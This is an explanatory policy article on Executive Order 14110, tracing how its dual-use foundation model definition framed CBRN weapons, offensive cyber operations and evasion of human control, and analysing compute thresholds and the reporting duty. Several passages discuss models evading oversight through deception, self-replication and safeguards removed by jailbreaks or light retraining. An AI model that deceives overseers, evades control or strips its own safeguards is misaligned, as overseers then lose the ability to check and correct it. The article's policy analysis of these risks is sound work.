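# How Executive Order 14110 and its agency reports framed chemical, biological and cyber misuse of AI

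## What the order was and where its three categories came from

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its full title was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Among other things, it defined a class of AI models by the harm they could help someone do, and gave three examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the evasion of human control. Federal agencies then had to base reports, tests and reporting rules on those examples.

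Most of the order has nothing to do with weapons. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and sets out eight policy goals, including goals on competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. It also gives instructions on visas for AI researchers. It addresses weapons and cyberattacks in two places. Section 3(k) defines the "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose AI model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Section 4, on safety and security, assigns the work.

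### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell a department to write a report, propose a regulation, run a test programme or use a power that Congress has already granted. A president cannot use one to create a crime, appropriate money or override a statute, and can use one to impose requirements on a private company only where existing law allows it. The next president can cancel the order by signing a new one.

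These limits show in the wording of Order 14110. To make AI companies report on their models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for the national defence. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules about the foreign customers of American cloud companies. For makers of synthetic DNA, the order called for a framework to "encourage" them to check what they sell and to whom. It put pressure on them indirectly, by telling agencies that fund life-science research to require the researchers they fund to buy from makers who follow the framework. Independent regulators fall outside the order's definition of "agency", so the order only encourages them to contribute. The Energy Department had to carry out its testing plan only as far as the law and its budget allowed.

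The Washington think tank Third Way (2026) complained that safeguards for the most advanced models had been put in place and removed several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

### Foundation models and dual use

The phrase "dual-use foundation model" combines "dual-use", a term from export control, with "foundation model", a term from computer science. A foundation model learns from a broad body of data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Training usually starts with the model predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from researchers at universities, think tanks and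 AI companies, contrasts such models with narrower ones that recommend videos or generate music. Regulators worry about the breadth of foundation models because a company that trains one to be good at chemistry homework and debugging code may also give it other skills in chemistry and code.

In export control, "dual-use" describes civilian goods, software and technology that can also be used for military purposes or to make weapons of mass destruction. A precision machine tool, for example, can shape parts for a car or a uranium centrifuge. The US Commerce Department lists such items with their technical specifications and requires a licence to export some of them, depending on the destination, buyer and purpose. The order applied the term to AI models. Section 3(k) describes a dual-use model by how well it performs at dangerous tasks, which a specification sheet can't show. The resulting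 duties fall on companies developing models in the United States, whether or not they export them.

### Who had to deliver what

Most of the tasks in section 4 had a deadline, usually counted in days from the signing. The table lists those that concern weapons, cyberattacks and the control of models. In the table, red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or produce harm. A testbed is a facility equipped for rigorous, repeatable testing. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine a model's outputs, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model.

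| Section | Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming; an initiative on evaluating harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days |
| 4.1(b) | Energy | A plan for model evaluation tools and testbeds covering nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | 270 days |
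| 4.2(a) | Commerce | A requirement that developers of dual-use foundation models, and owners of very large computing clusters, report to the government | 90 days |
| 4.2(c) and (d) | Commerce | Proposed rules on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, and on checking the identity of customers of foreign resellers | 90 and 180 days |
| 4.3(a) | Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure | Assessments of AI risks in each sector, sent to Homeland Security | 90 days, then yearly |
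| 4.3(b) | Defense and Homeland Security | Pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software; then a report on the results | 180 and 270 days |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | A report to the president on AI and CBRN threats | 180 days |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | A contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days |
| 4.4(b) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | A framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days |
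| 4.6 | Commerce | A public consultation and report on models whose weights are widely available | 270 days |
| 4.7 | Chief Data Officer Council | Guidelines for checking whether federal data could aid CBRN weapons or autonomous cyberattacks | 270 days |
| 4.8 | National security adviser and a deputy chief of staff | A proposed National Security Memorandum on AI | 270 days |

The reporting duty thus came due at the end of January 2024, six months before NIST had to finish the testing guidance the reports were supposed to follow. Until that guidance appeared, section 4.2 required companies to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list does not match the three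 examples in section 3(k), and the origins of the two lists help explain why.

### The lists of 2023

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test their models for capabilities that could cause extreme harm, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. They gave a non-exhaustive list of nine such capabilities. They wanted developers to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends itself. The definition in Section 3(k) is likewise based on what a model can do, and it still applies if the developer adds safeguards.

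Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities dangerous enough to justify regulation. They deliberately excluded narrow models, even harmful ones. They thought more targeted rules should cover a drug-discovery system that other researchers had used to search for toxic molecules.

The third list came from the government and the companies together, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published that July. The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2023). One of their promises was to red-team new models before major public releases, giving significant attention to five kinds of risk. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the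 same subjects took effect. Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, regretted that the administration's activity on AI safety had mostly produced non-binding statements, and thought that going further would require Congress. The administration was also developing an executive order, according to its fact sheet on the promises, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

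| Capability or risk | Shevlane and colleagues, May | Anderljung and colleagues, July | Company commitments, July | Order, section 3(k), October | Order, interim testing list, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Any, with a bioweapon as the example | Biological, chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear | Biological |
| Offensive cyber operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
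| Deception or evasion of human control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use of tools, control of physical systems | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Persuasion or disinformation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Political strategy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Long-horizon planning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Building other AI systems | Yes | No | No | No | No |
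| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bias and discrimination | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The interim testing list repeats the company commitments, but omits bias and narrows weapons to biology. The definition in section 3(k) is closest to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They wrote of models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". The order's first example combines their non-expert who designs and synthesises a weapon with the phrases "barrier of entry" and "acquire, or use", which echo the commitments. The definition's opening words, about broad data and self-supervision, follow a description of a foundation model that the paper quotes from earlier work. None of the three earlier lists mentions nuclear weapons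 by name.

So the order's definition and its first set of testing questions come from different documents. As a result, a company could answer every interim question without testing a model for deception, even though deception is central to the third category.

Several lists include biology and cyber, but their agreement is weaker support for those categories than it looks because the lists were not drawn up independently. Seven people signed both research papers, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose companies then made the July commitments, helped write both. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledged that they had little evidence. They thought that models at the time did not yet appear to have the capabilities on their list. They allowed that finding software flaws automatically might help defenders more than attackers. They said it was unclear how models would develop with respect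 to deception, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. They described their definition as "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". The presidential order issued four months later included a good part of that definition.

The most conspicuous omission from the order's October definition is persuasion, though the order's opening lines name disinformation as a harm and section 4.5 deals with labelling AI-generated content. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to the US government, had warned lawmakers that large models could be used for cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation at scale, as FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported. Both research papers had also included persuasion. The order gives no reason for leaving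 it out. Perhaps a duty to report how persuasive a model is would have come too close to regulating speech, but that is a guess. AI developers kept testing for it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, notes that Mary Phuong and colleagues went on to evaluate Google's Gemini models for persuasion and deception alongside cybersecurity, self-proliferation and CBRN risks.

### Who shaped the text

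Press accounts of the drafting focus on RAND. The fullest summary is in a hostile source, a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist and other staff at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. The letter also reports that Matheny had acknowledged, days before the signing, that RAND helped with the drafting, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

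Cruz went further and claimed that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that autumn. The official was Jeff Alstott, a former White House technology adviser, and his testimony allows a check. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for the following:

- Owners of large computing clusters should report them, secure them and know who runs very large computations on them. The order requires the reports, and proposes identity checks only for foreign customers.
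- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should have to maintain proper security. The order uses the same number as its interim threshold for general models, but developers need only describe their security.
- An independent assessor should examine those models, as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and unsafe ones could be held back. The order asks for companies' own test results, and section 4 gives nobody the power to hold a model back.
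- Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems. Section 4 creates none.
- Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines should have to know their customers, and there should be mandatory screening of all but the shortest sequences. The order has the voluntary framework with the funding condition. (These were two separate recommendations.)

Section 4 covers much of the same subject matter as Alstott's proposals, which is consistent with the report that RAND contributed to it. But it omits his strongest proposal, the power to stop a release, and reduces several others to a duty to inform. Cruz's broader charge that section 4 was a plan to control speech fits the text poorly, because disinformation is the item that was dropped from the definition.

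Other critics focused on funding. The letter says RAND received $16 million in grants in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, while The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives $25 million. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Cruz was therefore wrong to call it the charitable arm of the AI companies, though Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The same article says that Matheny, while serving in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White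 House staff. The article concedes that such ties do not show donors dictating anyone's views, and its documents concern hiring, not the wording of the order.

In May 2023 OSTP also invited public comments on national AI priorities, and CNAS's *Response to OSTP* (2023) recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of frontier models. Anderljung and his co-author Tim Fist held positions at CNAS. The paper they co-wrote lists no one from RAND. It was public more than two months before Alstott testified, and its appendix already gave 10^26 operations as a possible threshold. RAND's reported drafts may explain many of section 4's requirements, particularly the cluster reports and DNA screening, but the published papers are the better-documented source for the three categories.

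## The definition of a dual-use foundation model, clause by clause

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model in two sentences. In the Federal Register text, the first sets four conditions on a model's training, size and range of uses, adds a fifth about danger, and ends with the three examples. A model must meet all five conditions. Under the second sentence, a model that meets them still falls within the definition if it has safeguards.

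### Data, training method, size and range

The first clause requires that a model be trained on "broad data", which the order does not define. A model trained on web pages, books and computer code clearly meets this requirement, while one trained only on protein sequences does not. Readers could disagree about a model trained only on the world's chemistry journals.

The model must also "generally" use self-supervision. Chatbot developers usually follow self-supervised training with further training on examples and ratings from people, and the word "generally" keeps those models within the definition.

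The size condition is "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters here are the model's weights. "Tens of billions" could mean ten billion or, on a strict reading, twenty. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that section 4.6 called for from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses 10 billion. Computer scientists generally use "foundation model" without any minimum size, according to NTIA's *Glossary*, the web version of the report's list of terms.

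The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". This overlaps with the requirement for broad training data, but it concerns the finished model. If a company took a model trained on broad data and narrowed it until it could only sort customer complaints, the result would meet the data condition but not this one.

### Performance at dangerous tasks

The fifth condition separates a dual-use model from other large general-purpose models. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on "tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

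In this wording, "serious risk" describes the task a model can perform. A model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers qualifies even if nobody is likely to use it that way, so a company can decide whether its model fits without estimating the probability of an attack. The order sets no minimum level of harm for a "serious" risk, whereas Shevlane and colleagues gave figures for deaths and dollar losses when they defined "extreme" harm.

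Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, explained the definition's wording on modification in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes CNAS published three days after the signing. He wrote that training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one afterwards can cost a few hundred dollars. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals.

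Removing refusals gives users access to an ability the model already has. Adding a new ability, for instance by training the model further on specialised chemistry data, is harder because it takes the right data and the skill to use it. The order does not specify how much money, time or skill a modification can take and still count as easy.

The words "such as by" then introduce the three categories as examples, so a model could also qualify by posing some other serious risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST responsible for testing advanced models, went beyond these examples in its first draft guidelines for developers. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), cites section 3(k) for its scope but also covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Persuasion, which the order's drafters left out,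 could also qualify a model if someone showed that it posed a serious risk to security. However, a company can't tell from the text what else it should test for.

### Three small threat models

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what result. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, recommends that developers write one for each kind of misuse they foresee, covering the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the AI model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. Each of the order's three examples contains part of such a threat model.

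| | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber operations | Evasion of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Non-experts | Not stated | The model, on the usual reading |
| What the model does | Lowers the barrier of entry | Automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Deceives or obfuscates |
| What it affects | The design, synthesis, acquisition or use of a weapon | A wide range of potential targets | Human control or oversight |
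| How much is enough | "Substantially" lower | "Powerful" operations | Not stated |

The CBRN example joins its list of steps with "or", so substantial help with any one of them is enough. But the steps are not equally hard. NTIA pointed out that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the highest barrier, because someone still has to produce the pathogen, toxin or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. A model might therefore make design much easier without bringing a non-expert much closer to having a weapon. NTIA also wanted future studies to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, whereas the order puts all four in one phrase.

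The cyber example requires both discovery and exploitation of flaws. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would fall outside the example, though it might still qualify under the definition's general wording. The example also does not say who the attacker is, which causes more trouble. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that a criminal group and a nation state might use automated discovery of flaws in different ways, and that developers should treat them as separate threats. Without a stated actor, a tester does not know whose existing skills to compare the model with.

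The word "permitting" in the third example leaves unclear who evades control. NTIA took it to mean AI systems that escape human control, perhaps by copying themselves, and called the risk "as-yet speculative". In the same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways *people* might misuse a model. The two bodies, both in the same department, had apparently read the phrase differently. Scharre thought all three risks in the definition were "somewhat speculative", although he saw early signs of the relevant abilities in the best models of 2023.

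### Why safeguards do not take a model out

A refusal or a content filter limits what a service will do for its users, but the capability stays in the weights. It becomes available again if someone tricks the model into answering (a "jailbreak"), retrains it slightly, or steals the weights. If the order had exempted models with safeguards, companies could have removed their most capable models from the definition by declaring the safeguards adequate, and the government would not have received the test results it needed to check that claim.

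The point matters most for open weights, which anyone can download. According to NTIA, once weights are released, users can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer see or stop what they do. Nor can the developer realistically withdraw the weights. The French company Mistral, for instance, released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. With a closed model, the provider can at least filter requests and close accounts. Section 4.6 of the order cites the removal of safeguards as its example of the security risks of open weights, but section 3(k) applies to both open and closed models.

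Later research has supported the decision to ignore safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken the best of these methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it. Once somebody shares an altered version, ordinary users can download it without needing that team's skills.

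Filtering hazardous material out of the data before training might, however, take a model out of the definition. The model never acquires the capability, and Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining far better than models that developers had patched after training. A filtered model might therefore not be "easily modified", although a user could still supply the missing information through a search tool while the model is running.

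Developers can also delay the release. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer cited dual-use risks and gave vetted security partners access first. The developer then widened access and released the weights only after the safety evaluations.

### Three models run through the definition

Suppose that a company has trained a chat model with 200 billion parameters on web text, books and code. Tests with its refusals turned off show that it can find and exploit flaws in many kinds of software. In the first case, the company offers the model only through its own website, where the model refuses requests to do this. In the second, the company publishes the model's weights. The third case is a biological design tool, an AI model that learns from biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins. It has 3 billion parameters, its developers trained it only on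 protein sequences, and it performs well at a design task that could help a weapons maker.

| Clause | Chat model on a website | Same model, public weights | Small biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-supervision | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Tens of billions of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wide range of contexts | Yes | Yes | No |
| High performance at a seriously risky task, now or after easy modification | Yes, once someone removes the refusals | Yes, and outsiders can remove them | Yes, by assumption |
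| Effect of safeguards | None | None | None |
| Dual-use foundation model? | Yes | Yes | No |

The chat model stays in the same class if the company publishes its weights, but anyone with the hardware and some skill can then carry out the modification. Before that, only the company and perhaps a few clever users could. The test results matter more than the method of release. If the model had done badly at every dangerous task, and further training had not helped, it would fall outside the definition despite its size.

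The design tool fails three conditions, so the definition excludes it however well it performs the dangerous task. That is odd for an order so concerned with biological weapons. In the notes from CNAS, Tim Fist called narrow biological models "a pretty clear way for someone to cause a lot of harm" in the near term. He pointed to the drug-discovery system that researchers had, in effect, run in reverse. NTIA also thought the discussion should include sufficiently capable design tools of any size, and noted in 2024 that tools above 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear.

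The order partly makes up for this by setting a separate, much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But that threshold is part of a reporting duty that covers "potential dual-use foundation models", so a developer could have to report a sequence model under that label even if the model did not meet the label's definition.

### Size and "non-experts"

Parameter count is a poor guide to danger, as the Commerce Department's own agencies acknowledged. NTIA wrote that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that better designs and training methods let small models match larger, older ones. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called size, data and computing power useful rules of thumb with "limited precision".

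The parameter floor is easy to check and spares universities and small firms from testing every model they make. New dangerous abilities were also most likely to appear first in large models. But the critics are right that the floor excludes dangerous small models, because a model must meet every condition in the definition. The number it misses will grow as training methods improve. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to keep updating the technical conditions for reporting, but not the parameter floor in section 3(k).

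The word "non-experts" is easier to defend. It leaves out trained chemists in a terrorist group and governments, which have the money and laboratories that a lone amateur lacks, but the CBRN category is only an example, and the general wording about serious risk mentions no actor. The interim testing list in section 4.2(a) also refers to "non-state actors", which covers skilled groups as well as amateurs. One reason to begin with amateurs is that a state weapons programme already employs the experts whose knowledge a chatbot might imitate, so the model would probably make less difference to it.

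The focus on non-experts still has a drawback, because an expert group stuck on one difficult step might gain more from a model than a beginner stuck on every step. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. A company that recruited only novices for its tests would miss both problems.

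### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for measuring marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to what already exists from closed models, web search and other tools. For example, if a language model gives accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, the answer alone is little evidence of added risk. The paper is about open weights, but its argument also applies to section 3(k), because high performance at a dangerous task doesn't show that a model increases the danger.

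They proposed an analysis in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies on biosecurity and cybersecurity both lacked evidence of marginal risk. The researchers stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but the studies alone could not show that open models had increased the danger.

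Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the automated discovery of software flaws, which is half of the order's cyber example. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with an open model. Attackers already had free tools for it, including fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. It therefore needs checking again with each generation of models. By contrast, they found that open models already added considerable risk in the case of fake intimate images of real people.

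The order's wording partly addresses the objection. "Lowering" a barrier implies a comparison with how high it was before, so the CBRN example already contains a rough test of marginal risk. The cyber example's reference to "powerful" operations provides less of a test.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to policy because the baseline moves. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound from one release to the next, even when each looks acceptable on its own. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the release before it, the chance would end up about 63 per cent higher than it began. NTIA, which adopted the marginal approach, added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

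The strength of the objection depends on how the government uses the definition. High performance at a dangerous task is not enough reason to ban a model, and Kapoor and colleagues are right to ask what the ban would prevent. But the order used the definition to decide which developers had to report and share test results. A broad definition makes sense for that purpose, because nobody can work out a model's marginal risk before testing it. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete method for release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

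### How the Commerce Department reused the wording

Between July 2024 and January 2025, Commerce Department bodies published four documents that used the definition, and each omitted or changed part of it.

NTIA's report on open weights, which drew on 332 public comments, counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three tests. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from other technologies and from AI models outside the definition. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation, which cannot be recalled. Under the second test, a 20-billion-parameter model's risk does not count as marginal if a 9-billion-parameter model, which falls below the definition's parameter floor, is just as dangerous.

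On the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA could not say that restrictions on open weights were justified, nor that they never would be. According to its report, no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN tasks than the internet did, and the marginal cyber risk was unclear. NTIA advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. It proposed tracking, among other things, how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The accompanying fact sheet from NTIA (2024) summarized the advice as monitoring the risks without restricting the open weights of current systems. NTIA also noted that if the government waited for evidence to justify a restriction, that evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model was already out.

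NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI also known as AI 600-1, quotes the definition in a footnote but stops before the condition about danger. The quoted part would fit any large general-purpose model. Two of the guide's twelve risks follow the order closely. One covers CBRN information and capabilities, and the other covers lower barriers to cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. The guide has no category for evasion of human control. NIST explained that it had left out speculative risks and kept to those with empirical evidence, but it did not apply that rule evenly. The CBRN entry begins "In the future" and cites trials in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides.

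Both drafts of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, AI 800-1, reproduce the whole definition, including the sentence on safeguards. However, they cover only deliberate misuse, which excludes a model that evades control without anyone telling it to. The first draft includes a phrase about aiding deception, which recast the third category as a form of misuse, but the second omits it. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on loss of control.

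Marginal risk became more prominent over the same period. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended comparing a model with the other tools available to an attacker, and cited Kapoor and colleagues. In the second, it wrote marginal risk into the scope of the guidelines. Both drafts leave out smaller, specialised models but acknowledge that people can misuse those too.

The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. It continued to invite comments on the guidelines until 15 March (NIST, 2025), although they still took their central definition from the revoked order.

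## The compute thresholds and the duty to report

Section 3(k) defined dual-use foundation models but imposed no duty on their developers. Section 4.2(a) created the reporting duty by requiring the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from anyone developing a "potential" dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered, and set interim thresholds until then. These thresholds were based on computation, so a developer could determine whether it had to report without testing its model for weapons knowledge or hacking skill.

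### The legal basis

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where needed to enforce the act. The president can use the same power to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls. BIS regularly uses it to survey industries, and must keep the answers confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence.

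The choice of statute affected the reasons the government gave. BIS set them out in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register that September. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies were building the largest models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. The answers would also help it decide whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds of model. BIS discussed misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors last, and even then it wrote about preparing the defence industry.

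The order framed the duty to report as a study of industrial capability, rather than singling out these models for the harm they could do. This probably made the duty easier to defend in court, because section 705 expressly covers such studies.

### What companies had to report

A developer had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how it guarded them, the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done in response to those results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

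Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the test results had to cover four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence events, and self-replication. This interim list covers fewer kinds of weapons than the definition in section 3(k) and omits deception, but it is broader in other respects. It drops the conditions in the definition's cyber example, so even a test showing that a model could help a person exploit one flaw in one program was reportable. The phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" resembles the order's general definition of AI and, read literally, covers an AI agent that books a flight.

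The larger weakness was that the order did not require companies to conduct any such testing. According to its text in the Federal Register, they had to submit the results of any they had "conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons could truthfully report that it had no results.

The interim list also lasted longer than the word "interim" suggests, since the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines for developers were still a draft when the order ended. BIS repeated the four subjects when it explained the reasons for its proposed rule, but the binding text required only results from "relevant" red-team testing, which left the bureau free to choose what to ask.

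### The thresholds in numbers

The order set three temporary thresholds for the duty to report. The duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered any computing cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, were linked by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

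A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each parameter. The proposed rule also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

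Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

This model is several times larger than the definition's minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters, but its training used less than a tenth of the compute threshold. It would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations when trained on the same text. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used, so a very large model can still take relatively little computation to train.

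Two published models illustrate where the biological threshold fell. Evo, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, has 98 billion parameters in its largest version. The company put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations.

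| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Threshold | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model at the definition's floor, 15 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 9 × 10^23 | 10^26 | No |
| Language model, 15 trillion tokens | 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No |
| Language model, 50 trillion tokens | 400 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| Evo | 7 billion | About 1.3 × 10^22 | 10^23 | No |
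| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Yes |

ESM3 exceeded the biological threshold about tenfold, using roughly as much computation as the smallest language model in the table. Its developer could still have argued that ESM3 wasn't trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, since it also learned from data on protein structures and functions.

The cluster threshold follows from the model threshold. A cluster running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At that speed, it could train the 100-billion-parameter model above in 25 hours and pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of the maximum, reaching 10^26 would take about 29 days. A cluster one-tenth the size, which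 its owner did not have to report, could reach 10^26 in about nine and a half months, also running at 40 per cent.

The order did not specify how precise the numbers in these operations should be. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold using 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 using 8-bit numbers. Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Colossus 1 data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 of them, which put it almost exactly at the threshold by the 16-bit count and at double the threshold by the 8-bit count. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months from August 2024. That trend implies a record almost nine times the capacity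 of Colossus 1 by June 2026.

### From a survey to an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly the companies had tested their models or whether any of the answers alarmed the government.

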